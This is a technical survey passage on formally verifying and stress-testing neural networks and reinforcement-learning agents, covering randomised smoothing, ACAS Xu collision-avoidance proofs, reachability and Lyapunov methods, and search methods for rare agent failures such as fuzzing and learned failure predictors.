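Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common label. It gives a statistical guarantee about this vote instead of a proof about the network. The method works with networks of any size or design because it uses only their outputs.

If the network gives the winning label with probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, the vote can't change within a Euclidean radius of

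R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. Cohen and colleagues proved this in 2019. To see where it comes from, suppose a flat boundary separates the winning label from the others. If noisy copies land on the winning side with probability p, the image must lie σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the boundary. Moving it straight towards the boundary lowers the probability, which reaches one half when the image arrives. The theorem shows that a flat boundary is the worst case: for no other shape can the winning label lose its majority after a shorter move.

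With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. In practice p is unknown, so the classifier uses a lower bound estimated from a sample. Even if all n votes in the sample agree, p may be less than 1, for the same reason as in the 3/n rule. At 99.9% confidence, we can conclude only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n).

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p | Certified radius (σ = 0.25) |
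|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 0.95 |

Increasing the number of runs a thousandfold makes the radius only two and a half times as large. Brau and colleagues regard the amount of computation and the merely probabilistic guarantee as serious obstacles to using the method. At 99.9% confidence per image, up to ten certificates in 10,000 could be wrong on average. The guarantee also covers only the vote, so a developer who certifies the vote but deploys the network alone has no guarantee.

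High dimension causes a further problem when the specification limits each pixel separately. A change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Certifying that radius requires σ of at least 0.46, nearly half the full brightness range, even if the vote of 100,000 copies is unanimous. For an image with 150,528 values, the length is 12.2 and σ must be at least 3.2, which is enough noise to hide the picture. Large images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, but 3.2 is still far too much. Later theorems show that other kinds of noise can't avoid this growth with dimension if the method relies only on the vote shares.

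### Whether small pixel changes are the right target

Nearly all these figures concern a small ball or box around an image. A serious objection is that the failures that matter in use mostly come from fog, glare, unusual angles and unfamiliar objects, which lie far outside the box. Even shifting a picture of black print on white paper by one pixel changes some values by the full brightness range, about 32 times the 8/255 limit. Brau and colleagues point out that the tiny changes inside the box rarely arise by chance, and that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable. If the network confidently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every image in the box around it.

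The box is still a reasonable input set for developing methods, because it is exactly defined and its worst cases matter if someone is trying to cause an error. Researchers have used other input sets to cover other kinds of failure.

One approach describes a realistic change with a few numbers, such as an angle of rotation. Randomised smoothing works well here, with the classifier rotating the image by random angles instead of adding noise to its pixels. If the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the winning label gets 90% of the votes, the same formula certifies rotations of up to 12.8 degrees either way. Because the angle is the only dimension, the problem with large images disappears. Rotating a digital image blurs it slightly, and two rotations in a row don't exactly equal one larger rotation, so a rigorous certificate has to allow for these effects. *Randomized Manifold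 Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) continues this line of work. Verifiers can also handle changes described this way, such as the tiny camera movements in the competition's MetaRoom benchmark.

For image changes that no simple formula describes, researchers use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic images from a short list of numbers. They join its output to the classifier's input and verify the pair as a single network. One competition benchmark does this for slanted handwriting. Another joins an image generator to a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers representing variation in the surroundings. A verifier can then cover a whole range of positions, which would be infeasible if every pixel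 were a separate input.

The proof holds only for pictures the generator can produce. If the generator's training images included no wet runways, the controller's behaviour on a wet runway remains untested, no matter how wide a range of positions the proof covers. Checking that the generator covers the real world is a statistical problem that the verifier can't help with.

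## Proofs about a policy acting over many steps

Because a policy works in a closed loop with its environment, a proof about an agent has to cover a sequence of decisions and the motion between them. Researchers have studied this problem most closely on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### ACAS Xu, one decision at a time

ACAS Xu issues advisories on when an aircraft should turn away from an intruder. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action has probabilities of leading from one state to another, and calculated the best advisory for every state. The resulting lookup table was more than 2 GB, which is large for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers compressed it into 45 neural networks of 300 ReLUs each, which together need less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time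 until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. It takes the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scores five advisories: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

In 2017, Reluplex checked ten properties of these networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The yearly competition now allows 116 seconds per check. One property is that the network never advises "no turn" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks in just under eight hours in total. Another property is that "no turn" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. This property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and that the specification was at fault.

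All ten properties concern a single decision. A policy that alternates between strong left and strong right every second satisfies the first property above, because it always advises a turn when the intruder is straight ahead. But the aircraft returns to its original heading every two seconds and keeps flying towards the intruder.

### ACAS Xu in closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They made the task as easy as they reasonably could by assuming perfect sensors, advisories followed exactly and at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A collision meant coming within 500 feet horizontally at the same altitude. Every encounter began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the system's range.

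They rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to a network. Everywhere within a grid cell the network then gives the same advisory, so running it once settles the whole cell, whatever the network's size or design. They started from all possible collisions and worked backwards one second at a time:

- For a set of states and an advisory, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been a second earlier.
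- They ran the network on each grid cell there and kept only the cells where it really gives that advisory.
- If no cells remained, nothing could lead to that collision. If the cells reached beyond 60,760 feet, an ordinary encounter could end in it.

A coarse grid divided the possible collisions into about 1.27 million sets. Within a minute, the search found encounters that ended in collisions, and the same collisions occurred when the encounters were replayed on the original networks without rounding. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the system switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. The networks were an early prototype, so we can infer little from these failures about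 later versions of the system.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder. Bak and Tran proved that no collision was possible when the aircraft controlled by the networks flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases, took 32 minutes, and holds only if the deployed system also rounds its inputs. They found a collision at 964 feet per second when using the original networks.

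They also ran random simulations for comparison. On average, 1.5 million encounters produced 17 collisions in level flight and 0.07 when the aircraft approached each other's altitude. In 150 million level encounters, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, although the backward search had found one at 882. From simulation alone, a tester would have known that the system could fail but could easily have concluded that fast aircraft were safe.

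Earlier researchers had proved closed-loop safety for simplified public versions of the system. One proof, for fixed aircraft speeds and smaller networks, took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's method took 61 seconds at the same speeds, although the older method could also allow for sensor errors and slow pilots. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid of a compressed network and a lookup table, designed to keep most of the memory savings while regaining a table's provable correctness.

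### Enclosing every state the system can reach

Rounding works only when there are few state variables, because each added variable multiplies the number of cells. Reachability analysis avoids the grid by starting with a set X₀ of initial states and calculating a set X₁ that contains every state the system could be in one step later, then X₂, and so on. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, no episode from X₀ can fail within the steps covered.

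The sets usually contain states that the system can't reach, and this error can grow with every step. Suppose the state is a single number x between −1 and 1, the policy chooses u = −0.5·x, and the next state is x + u. The true range halves at every step. An analysis that tracks only ranges bounds u between −0.5 and 0.5, and therefore x + u between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps it gives a range of about ±58, while the true range is about ±0.001. The computed range grows because the analysis ignores the dependence of u on x. Ignoring dependencies between values also makes interval bounds loose within a network.

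Better methods describe each later state as a function of the starting state. Here x₁ = 0.5·x₀ and x₂ = 0.25·x₀ exactly. Real dynamics contain sines and products, so tools approximate the motion by a polynomial and add an error term that covers the difference. These error terms still accumulate over the steps. If the resulting bounds are too loose, a tool can divide the starting set into smaller pieces and analyse each one.

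*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools for neural controllers, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table shows how long each of three tools took to complete a proof.

| Benchmark | States | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
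| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | no proof |
| Robot navigation, training on sets | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Drone | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no proof | no result | no proof |

The drone has the most state variables of any system in the table, yet two tools proved that it reaches its target altitude. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the set to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions. No tool has verified the docking benchmark, which has just four variables, although simulations suggest that its controller is safe. CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", and the specification is awkward because it sets a speed limit that rises with distance from the target.

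Frequent decisions also make proofs harder. A controller that balances a pole on a cart acts 50 times a second, or 500 times in ten seconds. Only CORA completed a proof for it, and that proof covered a starting set with less than 3% of the intended volume. Training also affects how hard a controller is to verify, as it does for image classifiers. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, but CORA verified the one trained on sets of uncertain states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single points.

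None of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compared five tools on the same 12 benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues (2026) found that essentially the same problems were solved, with some large gains in speed.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, apply verification methods for single networks to a whole episode. Their tool, CLIPPER, joins one copy of the controller per time step into a single large network and replaces the nonlinear parts of the dynamics with linear bounds. It can then carry linear bounds from the last step back to the first. When a bound is too loose, CLIPPER splits either a neuron or the range of a state variable, including at steps in the middle of the episode. With the same number of pieces, splitting at middle steps made the final reachable set 1.4 to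 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

The paper counts 10 of 12 problems as solved, but four of those 10 have specifications that are false in the version it used, and for those CLIPPER only calculated the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true specifications, failing on the drone and the docking spacecraft, while CORA proved five. On a simple car model, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, compared with 66 minutes for an older solver of a similar kind and 13 seconds for CORA. It is slower than CORA there probably because it stores each reachable set as a box, which fits badly when the set rotates. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) tightens the bounds on the controller itself by using its curvature as well as its slope. On a six-state drone, this substantially reduced how many cases the search had to examine.

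### Conditions that cover all future time

A reachability proof ends at its time limit, so a drone proved safe for five seconds might crash in the sixth. Lyapunov functions remove the limit. Suppose the state x changes at a rate f(x), which includes the effect of the policy, and the target state is 0. A Lyapunov function V gives every state a number such that

V(0) = 0,

V(x) > 0 for every other x,

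∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 for every other x.

V behaves like stored energy. The last condition means V falls along every path, so the system must settle at the target. In the one-variable example, which moves in steps, V(x) = |x| works because 0.5·|x| is less than |x| for every x other than 0, and this one comparison covers every future step.

In practice the conditions hold only within some region, and a path could leave it while V is still falling. The guarantee therefore applies to starting states with V(x) ≤ c, for some c small enough that all such states lie inside the region.

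Barrier functions prove the weaker claim that the system never enters an unsafe state. For a system that moves in steps, a barrier function B satisfies

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state,

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,

if B(x) ≤ 0, then B(next state) ≤ 0.

If gusts of wind add anything between −0.4 and 0.4 to the next state in the example, the system no longer settles at 0, so it has no Lyapunov function. But B(x) = |x| − 1 is a barrier function. If |x| is at most 1, the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 in size, so the system can never leave the range from −1 to 1 once inside it.

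The third condition concerns a single step, so proofs about single steps can show that a whole episode is safe if the property proved at each step guarantees the conditions needed at the next. The ten ACAS Xu properties don't do this. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses this idea for vertical collision avoidance. Earlier researchers had proved in a logic for physical systems that a certain range of manoeuvres is safe in each situation. Verifying the network then only requires checking that it always chooses from that range, without analysing the aircraft's motion again.

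### A learner that proposes and a verifier that refutes

No general method exists for finding a Lyapunov function, so researchers often train a neural network to be one. A network can satisfy the conditions at every sampled state and violate them at other states, so training alternates with verification. The learner produces a candidate V, the verifier searches for states where a condition fails, and the learner trains again with those states added to its data. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violations remain.

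*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a ReLU network for V. The ReLUs divide the state space into regions with flat sides, and V is linear within each region, which simplifies both checks. A linear function over such a region is lowest at a corner, so the verifier can test that V is positive by evaluating it at the corners. The gradient of V is a constant vector g within each region, so the condition that V decreases becomes g·f(x) < 0. Only the dynamics f are nonlinear in this inequality, and the verifier checks it with branch and bound.

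One of their test systems is

rate of x₁ = −x₁ + x₁·x₂, rate of x₂ = −x₂.

The system always settles at zero, but mathematicians have proved that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it everywhere. An early candidate network with eight neurons divided the state space into 16 regions, ten of which contained violations. The loop eventually found a valid network with 16 neurons and 73 regions. Successful runs took 8.3 seconds on average.

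The largest system in their experiments, a model of an epidemic spreading among ten connected groups, has no neural controller and took 77 seconds. The largest with a neural controller was a robot arm with four state variables, which took 53 minutes of the one-hour limit. Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that checking a ReLU candidate is co-NP-complete, so its worst cases are as hard as those of verifying other ReLU networks. A larger network can represent a more complicated V but is usually harder to check, and *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug dosing, describes this tension as fundamental.

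Two benchmarks in the yearly verification competition test such certificates. One is the drone-controller benchmark on which α,β-CROWN completed 68 proofs of Lyapunov conditions for a drone with six state variables that moves in a vertical plane. The other, cersyve, has nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task tests two properties: that every state the certificate accepts is within the safety limits, and that the system never moves from an accepted state to a rejected one. Ladner and colleagues note that these properties must hold over the entire state space, while most other benchmarks cover small sets around data points or only part of the space.

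*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also handles up to six state variables, again with a planar drone. If V is a control Lyapunov function, then in every state some available action decreases V. An engineer can use V to build a controller instead of verifying an existing one.

### Calculating the chance of failure

Many environments are random, and the worst case may be a disaster that almost never happens. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely failure is. It needs a finite list of states and the probability of each transition. The checker runs the policy once in every state to turn it into a table, then solves a system of equations for p(s), the probability that an episode starting in state s ends in failure. The value of p is 1 at failures and 0 at the goal. Everywhere else, it is the average of p over the possible next states,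 weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a robot has to cross two icy tiles. On each move it advances with probability 0.9, stays where it is with probability 0.09, and falls with probability 0.01. On the second tile,

p₂ = 0.01 + 0.09·p₂,

which gives p₂ = 0.0110. On the first,

p₁ = 0.01 + 0.09·p₁ + 0.9·p₂,

which gives p₁ = 0.0219. The calculation uses no samples, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply, and the equations can give even a one-in-a-billion failure probability directly. If nobody knows the probability of some event, such as how a pilot will respond, the checker can take the worst choice instead of an average.

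The difficulty is the number of states, since 12 variables with ten values each already make a trillion combinations. If the real variables are continuous, the result applies only to the discretised version unless someone bounds the difference between the discretised and continuous versions.

### When an attacker alters the observations

An attacker may be able to change what a policy observes without changing the real state, for example by interfering with a sensor. State-adversarial training prepares a policy for this by penalising it when a small change in the observation could greatly change its action. The bounds from certified training can then show, for a particular observation, that no change up to size ε alters the chosen action.

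If this certificate holds at every step of an episode, and the environment isn't random, the attacker can't affect the episode. The first action is the same as without the attack, so the second state is the same, and so on. This argument fails if even one step lacks a certificate. If 99.9% of steps have a certificate, an episode of 1,000 steps contains one step without one on average, and after it the agent may enter states that nobody checked.

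Suppose a policy chooses actions at random, and an attacker can change the probability of any set of actions by at most δ at each step. The chance of failure over T steps can then rise by at most T·δ. For this bound to guarantee a rise of less than one percentage point over 1,000 steps, δ must be below 0.00001, which is very strict.

Policy smoothing bounds the result of the whole episode instead. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation, as randomised smoothing does to images. If the noisy policy succeeds with probability p without an attacker, and the attacker's changes have a total Euclidean length of at most B over the episode, the chance of success is still at least

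Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable falls less than z standard deviations above its mean. With p = 0.99, this is 91% when B = σ and 63% when B = 2σ. The guarantee holds even if the attacker adapts to what happens during the episode. However, B is a budget for the whole episode. Spread evenly over 1,000 steps, it allows a change of only about B/32 at each. The policy must also perform well despite the noise, and p itself has to come from sampled episodes.

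### The largest systems so far

The largest proofs concern systems far smaller than the image classifiers that verifiers can handle.

| Method | System | State variables | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward reachability | Drone with a neural controller | 12 | Five seconds from a small starting set |
| Lyapunov function | Epidemic model, no neural controller | 10 | All future time |
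| Lyapunov function | Planar drone with a neural controller | 6 | All future time, within a region |
| Backward search with rounding | ACAS Xu networks | 8 | All encounters at own speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second |

### The model has to be right

Every proof about a policy over many steps depends on a description of the environment, and small changes to that description can reverse the result. In one of Sasaki and colleagues' benchmarks, a controller must swing a pendulum into a target range. Three tools modeled the controller as acting every 0.05 seconds and proved that it succeeds. The fourth, immrax, modeled it as acting continuously and found that it fails.

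The environment includes the people in the system, and whether a policy is safe can depend on how they behave. In a vertical collision-avoidance benchmark, an aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and descends at 22.5 feet per second. CORA and CROWN-Reach both prove that the aircraft stays clear of the intruder if the pilot always responds to advisories with the middle of the permitted accelerations, but both find a violation if the pilot always picks the worst permitted acceleration.

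The method of simulating time can affect whether a controller reaches its target. Two benchmarks concern a cart on a spring, and all four tools proved that the controllers in both reach the target. Akinwande and colleagues found that both controllers miss it when the motion is simulated in half-second steps, each using the speed at the start of the step. This approximation is crude. Without control or friction, the swing of a cart on such a spring should stay the same size, but ten of these steps make it three times as large.

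An engineer can allow for some error by adding a bounded disturbance to the model, like the gusts in the barrier example. The proof then covers every disturbance up to the bound, but the reachable sets grow and someone has to justify the bound. The competition's planar drone model has no such allowance for how it differs from a real drone. Its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so that verifiers would only have to handle ReLUs. The 68 proofs are about that network, and only measurements can show how closely a real drone follows it.

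## Experiments that search for an agent's rare failures

A search for failures needs no mathematical model of the environment, unlike the proofs in the previous section. But a good agent fails so rarely that the search has almost no failures to guide it.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues solved this problem with records from the agent's training. An agent fails often early in training, and the training program can log the starting situation and outcome of every episode. They used these logs to train a failure predictor, which estimates the probability of failure from the starting situation, how far training had progressed, and how much random noise the agent was adding to its actions.

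The search draws a large pool of starting situations from their ordinary distribution, so every situation it tests is one the agent could meet in ordinary use. It runs the agent only on the situation with the highest predicted risk, and if the agent succeeds, it draws a new pool. With a perfect predictor, the fastest search would run the agent repeatedly on the single worst situation, but a learned predictor makes mistakes and may be wrong about which situation is worst.

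They tried this in two simulators. In one, the agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it touched a wall. In the other, a humanoid with 21 joints had to stay standing from a given pose and failed if its head dropped below 0.7 metres. The table shows how many episodes each search needed on average to find one failure. Each cell gives the median across five agents, with the range in brackets.

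| Task | Random testing | Replaying failures from training | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | no better than random | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

With the predictor, the expected time to find a failure of the humanoid dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Being reasonably sure of seeing even one fall with random testing would have taken more episodes than training the agent did.

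For the humanoid, the predictor chose one pose from a pool of 10,000. Running the agent on the whole pool would have produced about 0.09 falls on average, and running it on only the chosen pose produced about 0.03, so that pose accounted for roughly a third of the pool's risk. The pool size didn't need careful tuning. With pools a tenth as large, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure rose to 23 for driving and 173 for the humanoid, still far fewer than random testing needed.

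Replaying old failures is simpler and often helps, but an agent may learn to handle those particular situations and still have the underlying weakness. One of the five humanoids no longer failed in any of the recorded situations, so the search had to use random testing instead.

### When weak and strong agents fail differently

The predictor is useful only if weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case in which the chance of failure is a product,

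f(x, θ) = g(x)·h(θ),

where g(x) is the difficulty of starting situation x and h(θ) is the weakness of agent θ. If an early version of the agent fails 100 times as often as the final one, it supplies 100 times as many examples from which to learn g. The predictor may badly misjudge h for the final agent, but this does no harm to the search. An error in h multiplies every score by the same number, so the ranking stays the same.

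The method doesn't work if the final agent's failures look nothing like those from earlier in training. For example, a humanoid might learn a new way of balancing late in training and begin to fall from poses that used to be safe. The predictor would rate those poses as harmless, so the search would skip them.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, provide some evidence on how often this happens. They reran logged starting situations with the final versions of three agents, which parked a car, balanced a humanoid and drove by camera. Of about 4,500 situations for the parking agent, 71 logged as failures now passed and 20 logged as passes now failed. The final agent failed in roughly 64 situations in total, so almost a third of its failures had been logged as passes. For the humanoid the share was more than half, though some of these changes were due to chance, because the same starting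 situation can end differently on another run.

Even so, predictors trained on the old logs ranked the final agents' failures about as well as they ranked the logged ones. Individual outcomes changed, but mostly the same situations remained difficult. This test is milder than the one on Uesato and colleagues' humanoid, because these agents still failed in 1% to 13% of the situations.

### Searching for simple mazes

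Ruderman and colleagues optimised the structure of mazes to make strong navigation agents do as badly as possible, instead of choosing from a random pool. This is how they found the simple mazes in which those agents never reached the goal. Mazes that caused one agent to fail often caused others to fail too, including agents with a very different network design.

Transfer between agents suggests that the failures probably come from something the agents shared, such as a bias in the mazes they trained on, rather than from an accident of one network's weights. The study was designed to detect such a bias. Transfer is also useful in practice, because a maze that took a long search to find on one agent can be used to test the next with little computation.

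### Choosing the likeliest disturbances

So far the tester has controlled only how an episode begins. In a simulator, the tester can also control chance events during the episode, such as gusts of wind, sensor errors and the behaviour of other people. Adaptive stress testing trains a second learner to choose these disturbances. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test a prototype of ACAS X, the family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu.

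If its choices were unrestricted, the second learner could cause a crash through a series of very unlikely coincidences. To discourage this, its reward at each step is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a large penalty if the episode ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence that ends in failure has the highest total reward. Suppose one route to a collision needs a single 1-in-1,000 event, and another needs ten events that each have a 1-in-3 chance. The totals are −6.9 and −11.0, so the learner should choose the single rare event, which is about 59 times as likely as the ten common ones together.

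In the ACAS X study, the learner controlled the random events in simulated encounters between aircraft and looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The collision-avoidance software was a black box with hidden internal state, so the learner acted by choosing the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. A form of tree search tried many sequences of seeds and spent more time on the promising ones. It found near mid-air collisions that the designers could replay and study.

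A later version ran ACAS X and the older system it was designed to replace, TCAS, through the same encounter and looked for cases where only ACAS X failed. The basic method may return a collision that no system could have prevented. The comparison helps with this because any collision that TCAS avoids was preventable.

Adaptive stress testing depends on the probabilities that engineers assign to each disturbance. If they underestimate how often pilots respond late, the search will also underestimate the probability of failures that involve late responses. The total probability of failure may also be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure, because thousands of less likely routes to failure can add to it.

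### Fuzzing agents

Fuzzing is an old software-testing method that feeds a program many random or slightly altered inputs until one makes it fail. To test an agent, a fuzzer picks one from a set of starting situations, called seeds, alters it slightly, runs an episode from it, and either keeps the altered version as a new seed or discards it.

MDPFuzz (Pang and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known fuzzer for agents. It more often selects seeds where a small change has a large effect on the agent's reward. It keeps an altered situation if the agent earned less reward than before, or if the episode passed through unfamiliar states, on the assumption that such states are more likely to reveal new failures. It measures familiarity by fitting a mixture of bell curves to the states of earlier episodes.

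Mazouni and colleagues rebuilt MDPFuzz and tested it on additional tasks. In most cases, the fuzzer found more failures with the familiarity model switched off. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, likewise report that simpler rules often beat the original guidance, and they used the updated version in their own tests. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, read the replication more favourably, as showing that the model works but is slow. They also found it slow in their own experiments, where it needed about 553 seconds to analyse one test on a humanoid with a 47-number starting pose. They switched it off because preparing 2,000 seeds would have taken more than 12 days.

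### Why the 2026 rankings disagree

Kang and colleagues ranked MDPFuzz first of six methods on all three of their tasks. Lin and colleagues found that it needed more tests than random testing on two of their four tasks and about as many on a third. When Xu and colleagues gave it 50 episodes, it averaged fewer than one failure on two of their three tasks. The studies differ in how often their agents fail, what they count, and how long the search runs.

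| Study | Failure rate in ordinary situations | What it counts | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | about 0.001% and 0.1% | episodes until the first failure | until one is found |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.06% to 0.23% | tests until the first failure | up to 100,000 tests |
| Kang and colleagues | 1.1% to 7.2% | distinct crashes | 12 hours |
| Xu and colleagues | 1.4% to 12.8% | failures not already in the log | 50 episodes |

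Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as distinct if the starting seed or the path to the crash differed. This measure favours a method that finds one weakness and quickly produces thousands of variations on it. The table below shows their results for a two-legged walking robot and for a car in CARLA, a traffic simulator. The researchers also clustered the crashes by the agent's behaviour, and "Kinds" is the number of clusters. All figures are averages of five runs.

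| Method | How it chooses tests | Walker: crashes | Walker: kinds | Car: crashes | Car: kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | alters seeds that are sensitive to change | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | draws at random | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | searches for failures with different behaviour | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | generates unusual situations with a diffusion model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
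| CureFuzz | favours episodes that a second network predicts badly | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | stops episodes that resemble earlier ones | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

Random testing came second on the walker mainly because it is fast. It ran about 445,000 episodes in 12 hours, 1.8% of which ended in a distinct crash, compared with 3.3% of the roughly 359,000 episodes that MDPFuzz ran. Some other methods ran out of seeds. CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 crashes in every run on the walker, which suggests that it dropped each seed after one crash. Guided methods did better in the car simulator, where an episode takes much longer, but MDPFuzz's crash count varied so much between runs that the exact size of its lead is unreliable.

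An agent's failure rate under random testing limits how much a search can improve on random testing. The walker failed in 1.6% of random episodes, so even a search that found a failure in every episode would improve on that rate by a factor of only about 60. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid failed about once in 110,000 random episodes, which allowed a factor of up to 110,000, and their search achieved about 3,100. Kang and colleagues' results are therefore useful for agents with common weaknesses but may not carry over to agents that almost never fail.

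Their most careful precaution was to count a crash only if an independently trained agent completed the same task from the same start, which excluded situations where success is impossible. This filter may also discard real failures, because the checking agent for the car itself failed 2.5% of the time.

### Using knowledge of the task

Lin and colleagues studied more reliable agents and measured how much testing it took to find the first failure. In their method, PRT, an engineer specifies which starting values make the task hardest, such as a high initial speed for a lunar lander. PRT starts testing near those values and spreads its tests as far apart as possible, without learning from the agent.

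In one dimension, PRT tests the point farthest from its nearest earlier test. If the earlier tests were at 0.2 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next would be at 1, which is 0.3 from the nearest test, while the midpoint between them, 0.45, is only 0.25 from each. This rule favours the edges of the scale, where the hardest values often lie. If the hardest values lie in the middle, PRT relabels the scale to put them at the edges. With many dimensions, finding the farthest point exactly is NP-hard, so PRT chooses one coordinate at a time.

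The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 runs.

| Task | Random testing | MDPFuzz | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 492 | 2,341 | 63 |
| Landing on the moon | 533 | 616 | 70 |
| Driving up a hill | 2,177 | 96 | 444 |
| Humanoid walking | 1,261 | 1,268 | 525 |

MDPFuzz's results depend on whether low reward indicates that the agent is close to failure. Every successful pole-balancing episode earns the same reward, so low reward can't guide the search towards failures. In the hill task, a region of low reward surrounds the failures, and MDPFuzz finds them quickly. Its figure of 96 episodes seems to exclude 2,000 successful episodes it received before the search. With those included, it would need about as many episodes as random testing.

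PRT was slower on the hill because the engineers' guess was slightly wrong. The failures lay to one side of the middle. On the humanoid, its advantage over two of the methods it was compared with was not statistically significant. PRT works best when someone understands the task well enough to say where it is hard, but the most worrying failures may be ones that nobody expected.

### Imagining the episode before running it

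DreamTest, Xu and colleagues' method, extends the failure predictor. An ordinary predictor goes straight from the starting situation to a probability. DreamTest learns a world model, a network that predicts step by step what the agent will do and how the environment will respond. For each candidate situation, it generates several imagined episodes and estimates at each step the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that such an ending is a failure. If an imagined episode has a 20% chance of ending early, with a 90% chance of failure in that case, and an 80% chance of running to the end, with a 10% chance of failure, its score is

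0.2·0.9 + 0.8·0.1 = 0.26.

The search averages these scores over the imagined episodes and runs the real simulator on the situations with the highest averages.

Xu and colleagues found two flaws in earlier evaluations of failure predictors. First, researchers had treated outcomes in the training log as the truth, although the final agent would pass many of the situations it once failed. Second, searches that started from logged failures could return those same failures and have them counted as finds. In one of the study's tests on the driving agent, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates, produced an average of 36.8 failures in 50 episodes, of which 33.0 were exact copies of failures in the log. The older way of counting would have included these copies and made the result look excellent.

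Not counting duplicates, the best version of DreamTest found more new failures in 50 episodes than the best rival predictors on all three tasks: 14.5 against 11.2 for parking, 21.5 against 17.6 for the humanoid, and 12.2 against 6.8 for driving. The humanoid difference could be due to chance. Imagining the episode also made almost no difference to prediction accuracy on the humanoid task, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the body falls. On the driving task, removing the imagined episodes more than halved the accuracy score, since a crash depends on how the car handles a long series of bends.

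### Agents that fail to cooperate

Agents that work together can fail as a group even when each acts sensibly from its own perspective. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) search for these failures by comparing the agents' estimates of how much reward they will collect from a given situation. Because the agents share a reward, their estimates should roughly agree, and a large disagreement may mean that they have incompatible plans.

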